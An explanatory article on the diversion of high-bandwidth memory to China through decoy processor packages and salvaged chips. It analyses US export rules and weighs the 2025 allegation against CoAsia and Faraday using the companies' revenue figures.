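# Diversion of high-bandwidth memory to China through intermediaries and salvaged chips

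## High-bandwidth memory and why China seeks it abroad

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in which a stack of memory chips sits right beside a processor. Nearly all leading AI chips use it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of the world's supply. Since the end of 2024, US export rules have barred the sale of HBM to China, although they treat memory already packaged with a processor differently. Journalists and industry analysts have reported since 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix memory still reaches Chinese chipmakers, attached to weak processors that serve only to get it across the border. Memory removed from imported AI chips is a second possible source. Both are forms of diversion, which means moving HBM to Chinese users in ways that break the controls or defeat their purpose.

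### Stacks and packages

The trade counts HBM in stacks. A stack consists mostly of DRAM dies, thin pieces of silicon that hold the data. Metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry signals through the dies. A base die under the DRAM passes data between the stack and the processor. When Samsung announced its HBM2E generation, it described a stack of eight DRAM dies on one base die, with more than 5,600 holes through each die and over 40,000 microscopic bumps connecting the layers. The stack in Micron's *HBM3E product brief* measures 11 by 11 millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick.

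A memory stack is useful only when connected to a logic die, the silicon that does the computing. The two sit side by side on an interposer, which is usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The finished component, with logic dies and stacks on one base, is called a package. A package built for AI computation is an accelerator, such as Nvidia's H200 or the Ascend 910C from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

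Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. It equals the number of data lines times the rate of each line, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Every generation from HBM2E to HBM3E has 1,024 lines per stack. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, set a top rate of 6.4 gigabits per second per line for HBM3, so one stack delivers 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or about 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The table gives the best figures for Samsung's products, from AnandTech's *Samsung Launches 12-Hi 36GB HBM3E Memory Stacks with 10 GT/s Speed*.

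| Generation | DRAM dies per stack | Capacity per stack | Rate per line | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 8 | 16 GB | 3.6 Gb/s | 461 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 12 | 24 GB | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 12 | 36 GB | 9.8 Gb/s | about 1.2 TB/s |

The number of dies and the capacity can vary within a generation. Micron, for example, sells HBM3E in an eight-die, 24 GB version and a twelve-die, 36 GB version. The next generation, HBM4, doubles the number of lines to 2,048 and transfers up to 2 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026).

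Huawei's Ascend 910C carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on one of Huawei's large AI systems, describes two compute dies that share the stacks, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) identifies the chip in that system as the 910C. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on physics simulation, gives the whole package 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth, or 16 GB and 400 GB/s per stack, which matches HBM2E. Nvidia's H200 has six stacks of the newer HBM3E, with 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s in total. Its six stacks deliver 50% more bandwidth than the 910C's eight, so a Chinese designer would gain more from getting HBM3E than from getting additional HBM2E.

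### Why ordinary memory is no substitute

Ordinary DRAM stores data in the same way as HBM but connects to the processor differently. According to *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a standard DDR5 memory module plugs into a circuit board through 288 pins, while an HBM3E stack has 1,024. In the paper's comparison, the solder bumps for ordinary memory sit about 730 micrometres apart and carry about 0.1 TB/s per chip. HBM's bumps sit 36 micrometres apart and carry 1.2 TB/s, using roughly a fifth of the energy per bit.

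Adding more modules does not close the gap. A common DDR5 module delivers about 45 GB/s, and a modern server processor takes twelve of them. Their combined bandwidth of about 540 GB/s is still less than that of a single HBM3 stack. Dayo and colleagues add that circuit boards have no room for more modules and that pin counts are already at their practical limit.

This shortfall affects AI chips more than most other chips. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that encode its training, from memory at every step. If the weights on one chip take up 100 GB, each pass takes about 31 milliseconds at 3.2 TB/s and about 62 milliseconds at 1.6 TB/s. A faster logic die does not shorten this time. The chip can serve many users in one pass, but the pass still takes just as long.

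Huawei has already made this trade-off with its Ascend 950PR, in mass production since early 2026. The chip has the same 128 GB of memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI infers from the specifications and a purported photograph that the memory is close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM common in phones. Huawei aims the chip at prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, because prefill involves more computation per byte read than decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer. For decode, Huawei has a sister chip with HBM, the 950DT. Ordinary memory can therefore replace HBM for some tasks, which reduces China's need for HBM but comes nowhere near eliminating it.

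### From memory maker to buyer

The memory maker produces DRAM wafers, cuts them into dies, stacks the dies and tests the result. In normal trade, the largest customers, including Nvidia, buy stacks directly from the maker. Smaller customers often buy through a distributor, which resells the maker's products and handles credit, paperwork and delivery.

The customer is normally a chip designer, a company that designs a logic die and pays a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC to manufacture it. A designer without the staff to manage this can hire a design-service firm, which completes the design for manufacture, books the foundry and arranges the packaging. The firm may also buy the memory for its client. The memory maker's records then list a distributor or a design-service firm as the customer, while the company that wants the chip is one or two steps further down the supply chain.

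Stacks and logic dies go to a packaging house, a contractor that assembles and tests chips (also known as an OSAT, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). It bonds the parts to the interposer, mounts the interposer on its base and tests the assembled device. Some foundries do this work themselves. The accelerator then goes to the buyer, typically a server manufacturer or data centre operator.

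Packaging matters most for export control because it makes the memory a component of a processor. Until then, the memory is a separate product with its own part number and its own place in the control list. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) notes that the United States could aim a control at HBM only because factories make it separately and join it to the processor later. In ordinary business, nobody has a reason to separate the two again. Memory accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to the same article, and a failed attempt to remove it would waste it.

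### The shortage in late 2026

The three foreign makers held 97% of HBM wafer production at the start of 2026, according to AI Frontiers. In the second quarter, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (shares are rounded), according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, describe tight supply at all three and suspect that it makes them even less willing to risk breaching the controls for Chinese orders. A supplier that can sell every stack legally has little to gain from an illegal sale, although the same scarcity raises what a middleman can earn.

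China has only begun to produce its own HBM. By August 2026, its largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), had started making HBM3E in small quantities, The Information reported in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in late October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to Popa's summary of the report. In tests, it performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 than to its HBM3E. CXMT still expected limited production within two months, which Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, interprets as a sign of how short of memory the Chinese market is. As of 25 November, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year*, although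 Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without naming the source.

Money alone will not quickly fix China's shortage of HBM. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go*, divides making HBM into three problems: producing the DRAM dies, producing the base die, and bonding the stack together. US controls on chipmaking equipment affect the first two, mostly for generations that CXMT has not yet reached. Export rules do not restrict bonding equipment, but Wang and colleagues consider bonding CXMT's main obstacle because dies crack, warp and overheat as the stack grows taller.

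CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit its HBM production. Ordinary DRAM currently earns it far higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. The prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM took only about 5,000 of the company's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and will likely take about 30,000 by the end of 2026. They expect HBM's share to rise mainly because the Chinese government will want it to.

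Forecasts of China's HBM output for 2026 differ widely. In February AI Frontiers guessed that domestic HBM would be enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100, with eight stacks each. Epoch AI later estimated that it would be enough for about 240,000 Huawei accelerators with four stacks each. Epoch AI leaves out the quarter of CXMT's output that it assigns to other Chinese designers, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The poor yields reported in October make the lower figure more likely.

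A stockpile has covered the gap until now. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the controls took effect, and expects them to run out in 2026. It also expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year. Half of these use memory other than HBM, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the remaining third or so depend on foreign stacks, old or new. These estimates come from a model and have wide margins of error, but once the stockpile is gone, Huawei must either make fewer chips with HBM or find more of it.

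In September 2026 Huawei and three smaller Chinese designers, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose, according to Popa's summary of Reuters reporting. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing an investigation by The Information, reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. Memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Wang and colleagues believe that Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E over CXMT's product if they could get it through any channel, so the start of domestic production will not by itself end the demand for diverted memory.

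### Four sources of foreign memory

The foreign HBM in Chinese AI chips has at least four origins, which differ in legal status and in what they imply for export controls. Reports on these chips often don't distinguish between them.

The stockpile consists of stacks that Chinese firms bought while sales were still legal. Samsung supplied most of them. Using them in an accelerator built in 2025 or 2026 breaks no rule on memory exports, but the stockpile cannot be replenished.

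Licensed accelerators bring memory into China as part of a working product. The Trump administration decided to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, which contains six stacks of HBM3E. While those stacks remain in the H200, they add to China's computing power, but Huawei can't use them in its own chips.

The recent allegations centre on HBM packaged with decoy processors, which are weak chips included only so that the memory can leave the country. After arrival, a workshop removes the memory and throws the processor away. AI Frontiers describes an early version in which several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung memory loosely to very simple chips in late 2024 and early 2025. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that the method had begun to catch on among smugglers.

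Salvage means removing memory from an accelerator that was made, sold and imported as a real product. The physical work is similar to removing memory from a decoy package, but the economics differ. A decoy processor is cheap and disposable, whereas a working H200 is normally worth far more whole than in parts. Salvage would therefore make most sense for broken or outdated accelerators, unless the price of loose memory rose very high. Someone watching a technician remove HBM from a package could not tell salvage from the decoy route without knowing what the processor was.

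HBM stacks may also reach China without a processor attached. Wang and colleagues heard from people in the industry that some Chinese companies obtain HBM through foreign offices or partner firms in third countries, which re-export it. This is smuggling where no licence or exception covers it, and changing the rules on packaged memory would not affect it.

The generation of the memory helps distinguish these origins. Epoch AI describes the stockpile as largely HBM2E with eight dies, so Samsung HBM2E in an Ascend 910C could have come from the stockpile without any smuggling. Korean HBM3E in a new Chinese accelerator would be much harder to attribute to purchases made in 2024, but it could have come from a decoy package, a dismantled H200 or loose stacks.

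## What US law says about memory packaged with a processor

The US control on HBM comes from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had to comply with its HBM provisions from 31 December. Rules from 2022 and 2023 had restricted AI processors but left memory almost untouched, so Chinese firms could keep stockpiling it, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

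BIS made the change by adding HBM to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that need a licence for some destinations. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Powerful AI processors already fell under paragraphs a and b of ECCN 3A090, and HBM became paragraph c. An exporter therefore has to work out which paragraph, if any, covers an item. The answer is simple for a memory stack on its own, but much less clear for one packaged with a processor.

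### The density threshold

ECCN 3A090.c covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s/mm²). This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. BIS chose this measure over plain bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The control applies whether or not the memory follows the JEDEC standard for HBM.

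Micron's HBM3E stack provides about 1,200 GB/s on 121 mm², a density of about 9.9 GB/s per mm², which is nearly five times the threshold. Samsung's fastest HBM2E, at 461 GB/s, would have a density of about 3.8 if it took up the same area. Its actual area may differ, but it would have to be more than 230 mm², almost twice that of the Micron part, to fall outside the control. BIS stated that every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold.

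HBM2E is therefore controlled when sold on its own, and it is wrong to read the rule as covering only newer generations. The confusion may come from a second threshold, 3.3 GB/s/mm². CSIS describes this as the point where country-wide controls begin, and concludes that HBM2, the generation before HBM2E, can still go to China under strict checks while everything newer cannot. In the legal text, 3.3 is the ceiling for License Exception HBM, which conditionally allows some slower memory to be shipped without a licence. HBM2 is also controlled, but may qualify for the exception.

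HBM2E sits close to that ceiling. On the assumed footprint, Samsung's fastest version is above it, but the 400 GB/s per stack in Huawei's Ascend 910C comes to almost exactly 3.3. A precise measurement could therefore determine whether a slow grade of HBM2E qualifies for the exception, but the control would apply either way. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, also treats Samsung's HBM2E as "banned HBM" in a passage that appears in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*.

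### Memory inside a processor package

A technical note to 3A090.c excludes packages that contain both HBM and a logic die "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". BIS explained that its concern was HBM exported as a separate product. It considered the controls on other products sufficient for any HBM built into them.

That reasoning assumes the memory stays packaged with the processor. An Nvidia H200 needs a licence for China because of its processing power, so a second licence for the memory inside it would add little. But if the processor is too weak to need a licence, the controls on the finished product do nothing to stop the memory from reaching China.

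Under the note, HBM remains controlled by 3A090.c even when it is permanently attached to a die that serves as a control interface and includes a physical layer (PHY), the circuitry that sends and receives electrical signals. Such a die moves data in and out of the memory without computing anything.

Many products could fall between an interface die and an H200, and BIS did not explain where processing becomes the dominant function. The note sets no minimum computing speed or die size and does not compare the value of the processor with that of the memory.

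If the exclusion applies, the exporter classifies the package by its processing performance. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is in practice the chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors.

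Paragraph a covers any package with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers some chips with lower performance density, but none with a TPP below 1,600. A processor that performs fewer than 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and has no higher TPP at other bit lengths, is therefore outside both paragraphs. Neither calculation includes memory, so a weak processor packaged with eight stacks of HBM is treated the same as one with none.

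Exporters could also base an argument on the density formula. Under the note, they must calculate the density of a stack inside a package using the package's bandwidth and area. *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, gives the dimensions of an Nvidia Hopper processor with six HBM3 stacks as 58.40 by 55.20 mm. With 3 TB/s of bandwidth, its density is less than half the threshold.

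| Item | Bandwidth | Area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron HBM3E stack | 1,200 GB/s | 121 mm² | 9.9 GB/s/mm² |
| Samsung HBM2E stack, assuming the same area | 461 GB/s | 121 mm² | 3.8 GB/s/mm² |
| Nvidia Hopper package with six HBM3 stacks | 3,000 GB/s | 3,224 mm² | 0.9 GB/s/mm² |

Read literally, the formula would put many processor packages outside 3A090.c, whatever their dominant function. But that would make the exclusion nearly redundant, which suggests that BIS did not intend this result. "Package" could instead mean the housing of the memory alone. A company defending a shipment could still argue for the literal reading, and a prosecutor would have to answer it.

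### How the control reaches Korean memory

Much of Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory never passes through the United States, but BIS claims authority over certain foreign goods made with US technology, software or equipment. It does so under the foreign direct product rules, each of which applies to particular goods, destinations or buyers. The advanced computing rule covers 3A090.c. According to CSIS, it applies to both Korean makers because they use US chipmaking equipment to produce all of their chips.

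A company needs a licence to send HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, a US list of 24 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies a presumption of denial to companies with headquarters or a parent company in one of those places, and a presumption of approval to other firms that operate there, such as a Western company with a factory in China.

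Neither South Korea nor Taiwan is in the group, so a Korean maker can ship loose HBM to a Taiwanese customer without a licence, provided no separate restriction applies to the buyer or the intended use. Much legitimate chip production depends on such shipments, since Taiwan does a large share of the world's advanced packaging. The first leg of a diversion route can therefore look like normal trade, and may well be lawful.

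Under section 744.23 of the export regulations, a shipment of HBM to a country outside the group still needs a licence if the exporter knows that the memory is for a company with its headquarters or parent in China. A sale to Huawei's subsidiary in Vietnam, for example, would need one. Knowledge includes having reason to know, so avoiding questions does not protect the exporter. An exporter who sees a red flag, meaning a sign that the goods may be going to a forbidden user or use, must inquire. If the answers do not settle the matter, BIS expects the exporter to ask it for guidance or apply for a licence.

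Suppose a memory maker sells HBM stacks to a Taiwanese distributor and learns that a design-service firm will package them for a Chinese client. The maker could argue that the client will receive a processor, and that the loose stacks are going only to Taiwan. This is a good argument if the processor is real, because BIS intended the controls on the finished product to apply instead of those on the memory. The argument is much weaker if the maker knows that the client will remove the memory, because the client is then buying the HBM and the processor serves only as packaging.

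Other controls depend on who the buyer is and can apply even to goods outside ECCN 3A090. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration stopped TSMC in 2020 from manufacturing chips that Huawei had designed, on the ground that TSMC relied on US equipment. A supplier who knows that Huawei will use the memory may therefore need a licence even if the processor packaged with it is very weak. But the effectiveness of these restrictions depends on how much the supplier knows about the buyer. CSIS judges that before December 2024 they had not limited China's memory imports to a strategically significant degree.

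### The January 2025 presumption

Six weeks after the HBM rule, BIS tightened the checks on packaged chips with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS had found that customers could misstate the performance of the chips they ordered, and that foundries often had no reliable way to check. Under an earlier red flag, a package with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors called for further inquiry. BIS had since concluded that some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence.

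The new rule covers chips with logic dies made at the 16/14-nanometre process node or below, and those with any other logic die that uses non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging house that exports such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Unless the exporter can rebut that presumption, it must follow the licensing rules for powerful AI processors.

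Rebuttal always depends on someone's attestation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. One option is for an approved or authorised chip designer to attest that the chip performs below the limits. Until 13 April 2026, most designers headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country counted as authorised if they agreed to supply information for reports to BIS. Under the 2025 text, a designer not on BIS's approved list has since then counted as authorised only if it has applied to join the list, and that status ends 180 days after it applies.

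The manufacturer can also rely on an attestation that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, made either by a foundry that packages the chip itself outside China or by a packaging house on BIS's approved list. The count covers only logic dies made with the processes named in the rule, so it excludes the billions of transistors in an HBM stack's DRAM dies.

In 2025 and 2026, the transistor limit for rebutting the presumption is 30 billion, whether or not the package contains HBM. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without HBM, but stays at 30 billion for packages with it.

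A cheap 16 nm logic die falls within the presumption, but the presumption is easy to rebut. A 16 nm process fits very roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a 100 mm² die would have about 3 billion, a tenth of the limit. Reaching 30 billion would take around 1,000 mm² of silicon, more than standard chipmaking equipment can print as a single die. An approved packaging house could therefore truthfully attest that a decoy package is under the limit. The list of approved houses includes Taiwan's ASE Technology Holding, the parent of SPIL, the packaging house named in SemiAnalysis's account of the decoy route.

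The rule is a poor defence against decoys because BIS designed it to catch customers who pass off a strong processor as a weak one, and a decoy processor really is weak. The presumption also binds only the foundry and the packaging house, so a design-service firm does not have to apply it when it receives the finished package and sends it on to China.

A successful rebuttal establishes that the package is not a 3A090.a item, but not that its dominant function is processing, which is the condition for taking the memory out of 3A090.c. A packaging house could therefore give an accurate transistor count for a shipment that still needed a licence.

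A drafting error by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the rule harder for companies to apply. One paragraph of the note applies the presumption to packages with fewer than 30 billion transistors, but the accompanying explanation shows that BIS meant packages with more. BIS reprinted the paragraph unchanged in February 2025, when it corrected the table of licence requirements. The corrected table requires a licence to send 3A090.a chips to any destination. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule, the source of the worldwide requirement, but 3A090.a chips bound for China need a licence with or without that rule.

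### Whether a decoy package is lawful

SemiAnalysis calls the shipment of Taiwan's 16 nm decoy packages to China "technically allowed". The case for this view starts with the wording of the exclusion, since a logic die that runs calculations is a processor and memory in the same package exists to serve it. BIS could have set a minimum performance level but did not. It also knew that some packages with HBM would fall below the limits for AI chips, since License Exception HBM expressly provides for them and includes a duty to count stacks. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS noted that HBM sometimes ends up in consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI.

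A company could add that it is entitled to rely on the published text. If BIS thinks the exclusion is too generous, it can amend the rule, and there would be little need for proposals to amend it if the current wording clearly covered every decoy.

The opposing view gives more weight to the word "dominant". If nobody will ever run the processor, and the buyer pays for the package only to get the memory, processing can hardly be its main function. The treatment of interface dies supports this reading, since it shows that BIS did not consider the mere presence of logic enough. BIS's stated reason for the exclusion also supports it, because controls on the finished product can replace controls on the memory only if the customer intends to use the finished product.

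The physical construction could also matter. SemiAnalysis believes the packages it describes were built to come apart easily, and says it uses "packaged" in "the loosest way possible". If the processor and memory were never properly connected, a prosecutor could argue that the shipment contained loose HBM with another chip beside it, and that the exclusion therefore does not apply.

If the processor is a true decoy, the export is better read as unlawful. "Technically allowed" better describes the export of a weak but working processor that has genuine customers, some of whom later strip it for the memory. The two packages might look identical to a customs officer, so an investigator would need evidence of whether the processor worked, whether anyone had written software for it, and how the package's price compared with that of the memory alone. Messages showing what the seller expected the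 buyer to do would be even more valuable.

BIS left the question open in its December 2024 and January 2025 rules and in its February 2025 correction. It carried the exclusion over unchanged, without defining "dominant function" or discussing a buyer who plans to take the package apart. A later amendment could settle the matter for everyone. BIS can also answer individual companies through advisory opinions, so a supplier that was unsure could have asked before shipping.

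The exclusion no longer applies once a workshop removes the HBM stacks from the package, because they are then separate HBM again. The licence requirement for HBM covers transfers within China as well as shipments into it, and BIS defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same country. Selling the removed stacks to a Chinese chipmaker without a licence therefore breaks US rules, even if the package entered China legally. The same would be true of memory salvaged from an imported H200.

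The US government has little power to enforce that rule inside China. It has more leverage over suppliers elsewhere, because US regulations also forbid companies to deal in goods subject to the regulations if they know a violation is about to occur. A Taiwanese supplier that knew of the plan to resell the memory could therefore be liable. Its lawyers would probably reply that a foreign-made package outside ECCN 3A090 is not subject to US regulations, but that argument depends on the package's dominant function, which is disputed.

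## Company revenues and the 2025 allegation against CoAsia and Faraday

On 16 April 2025, SemiAnalysis published the first detailed account of the decoy route, naming three companies in Taiwan. It reported that CoAsia Electronics, which it described as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was selling HBM2E to the design-service firm Faraday Technology. According to the report, Faraday had the packaging house SPIL put the memory beside a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where the buyers removed the memory.

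Every step but the last resembles the normal trade in memory. CoAsia and SPIL could each have done their part without learning what the buyer planned, and an investigator reading one company's paperwork might find nothing odd. A sudden change in business volume is harder to hide, and SemiAnalysis based its public case on a chart of CoAsia's revenue, which it said had "exploded since 2025, right after these export controls came into force". The passage cites no sources for the rest of the account.

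It names no buyer either, only "Chinese companies". Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that Huawei was still receiving HBM through the "Faraday-CoAsia loophole". He did not explain how the memory got from Faraday's customer to Huawei.

The description of the processor also changed. In April it was described as a cheap logic die, but in September the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) said that CoAsia and Faraday had supplied "non-functional chips" with HBM. The difference could affect whether the co-packaged exclusion applied. There appears to be no published teardown of these packages, so outsiders cannot tell which description is right.

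### The jump in early 2025

Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their revenue every month. SemiAnalysis must have used those monthly figures, because CoAsia was not due to report its first-quarter results until 7 May, three weeks after the article. The quarterly accounts show the same jump and also include profit margins, which the monthly filings lack.

The CoAsia figures come from Simply Wall St, a stock-data service, and from Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Corp. (TPEX:8096)* (2025) and its 2026 update. The Faraday figures come from Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2025), Quartr's summaries for the first and second quarters of 2025, and the fourth-quarter 2025 summary on Google's page for the company. Faraday's revenue for the first three quarters of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from the growth rates and annual totals in those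 summaries. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold.

| Quarter | CoAsia revenue (NT$ billion) | Faraday revenue (NT$ billion) | Faraday gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 7.34 | 2.58 | 46.5% |
| Q2 2024 | 7.23 | 2.65 | 47.1% |
| Q3 2024 | 6.85 | 2.88 | 46.4% |
| Q4 2024 | 6.83 | 2.95 | 42.8% |
| Q1 2025 | 14.5 | 7.44 | 20.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 6.84 | 4.51 | 24.2% |
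| Q3 2025 | 5.50 | 3.24 | 33.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.83 | 2.81 | 42.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.2 | 2.59 | – |

CoAsia's revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2025, rising by NT$7.7 billion (about $230 million) from the previous quarter, and then fell straight back. In the preceding seven quarters, it had stayed between about NT$6.2 billion and NT$7.3 billion. Even in 2021, CoAsia's best year between 2020 and 2024, revenue averaged only NT$7.3 billion a quarter. The company has about 120 employees, and one very large order is enough to greatly change its revenue.

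Higher memory prices do not explain this jump well. Borecraft's *Taiwan semiconductor packaging revenue tracker* (2026) reports that the DRAM market was soft in spring 2025 and that the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya was barely earning NT$3 billion a month. CoAsia must have sold more goods than usual, or much more expensive ones.

The timing of CoAsia's revenue growth fits the allegation. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, after the controls were announced but before companies had to comply. CoAsia's revenue was flat that quarter, and even at $50 a stack, those shipments would have been worth more than all of it. Samsung must therefore have sold nearly all of them without going through CoAsia, and Patel and colleagues do call them direct sales. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply only once direct sales to China needed a licence, as one would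 expect if Chinese demand had moved to a channel through Taiwan.

CoAsia also earned a higher margin than usual on the extra sales. Its gross margin was between 2.6% and 3.3% in every year from 2020 to 2024, according to Stock Analysis. In the first quarter of 2025, its revenue was NT$7.2 billion higher than a year earlier and its gross profit about NT$500 million higher, a margin of about 7% on the additional sales. A distributor can charge more for scarce goods, but specialised parts also often carry better margins than ordinary memory, and a change in the book value of unsold stock can lift gross profit for a quarter.

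### Faraday's accounts

Faraday's accounts are better evidence than CoAsia's, which SemiAnalysis pointed to. Faraday earns money by licensing designs, charging fees for engineering work, and delivering finished chips, which it calls mass production. Nearly all of its growth in early 2025 came from finished chips, whose sales tripled within a quarter to NT$6.6 billion. Quartr attributes 78% of that to high-performance computing and AI.

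Faraday's revenue rose by NT$4.5 billion from the previous quarter, but its gross profit rose by only NT$0.24 billion, about 5% of the increase. Its gross margin had been above 40%. A design-service firm earns high margins on its own engineering and low margins on components that it buys and passes on to the client. Faraday was evidently passing on expensive components, and HBM is an obvious candidate.

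Faraday's revenue would also rise sharply and its margin fall sharply if a client ordered a genuine AI accelerator and asked Faraday to buy the memory for it, and the sales would count as AI. Faraday's other disclosures are also what a design-service firm moving into AI chips would report. It attributed its growth to mass production and advanced packaging, and in the same quarter it launched a service that arranges packaging for clients. It also reported a record number of new projects in advanced processes and packaging.

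The brief surge in sales is harder to explain if the product was an ordinary one. Chips that enter mass production usually ship for a year or more, but Faraday's sales of finished chips fell 42% in the quarter after the surge and by the end of 2025 were a third lower than a year earlier. A client might have bought everything at once because it feared new restrictions, or because it only wanted the memory.

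The two companies' accounts also provide a rough check on the link between them. Faraday's direct costs in the first three quarters of 2025 were about NT$6.4 billion higher in total than they would have been at the late-2024 rate. If the rest of its business cost as much to run as in late 2024, this is the most Faraday could have spent on the memory, logic dies and packaging together. CoAsia's sales jumped by NT$7.7 billion, so Faraday could have accounted for most of the increase, but probably not all of it. Either CoAsia had at least one other unusual customer that quarter, or some of the memory reached Faraday without appearing in its costs, for example because a client bought the stacks itself and gave them to Faraday for packaging.

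The test cannot prove that CoAsia sold Faraday anything. It shows only that the revenues are the right size and come in the right order, with CoAsia's peak in one quarter and Faraday's spread over that quarter and the next two. This lag is natural because packaging takes time.

SPIL's role cannot be checked from revenue figures. Its parent, ASE Technology Holding, had annual revenue of about NT$611 billion, so a fee for packaging CoAsia's memory would be too small to notice in that total.

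### The companies' replies

Faraday denied breaking any export rule and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, also told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover an HBM unit by desoldering it, a technical claim that can't be tested using financial accounts.

The first two denials are compatible with nearly everything in the allegation. SemiAnalysis called the shipments "technically allowed", so Faraday could have made them and still believed that it had complied. It could also have sold the memory to another Chinese company that passed it on to Huawei, without dealing with Huawei itself. Patel and colleagues describe that arrangement for the stockpile, which Samsung sold to Chinese customers who then "funneled this inventory to Huawei". In the denial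 as TechRadar reports it, Faraday does not address the questions that would settle most of the matter: whether it bought HBM2E from CoAsia, what processor it put beside the memory, and which company in China took delivery.

Wang's claim about desoldering, by contrast, directly contradicts the allegation. If the memory could not survive removal, no one would have bought the packages to strip them, and Faraday's revenue surge would need another explanation.

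CoAsia, SPIL and Samsung do not appear to have answered the allegation in public. Their silence is weak evidence, since lawyers often advise companies not to comment on possible export violations. Samsung made a general statement after analysts found its memory in a Huawei chip. According to an article reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, Samsung and SK Hynix both said they had stopped doing business with Huawei when the restrictions came in. Samsung's statement could be true even if the CoAsia allegation were correct in every detail, because Samsung's customer would have been a distributor in Taiwan.

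No court or regulator is known to have made a finding against any of the companies over these shipments. The allegation rests on SemiAnalysis's account and on company revenues consistent with it.

### Whether the flow stopped

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed the CoAsia and Faraday scheme had ended, "with revenue numbers returning to normal". They attributed this to their having exposed the scheme, first privately in late January and then in the April article. They added that other sources of smuggled HBM might remain.

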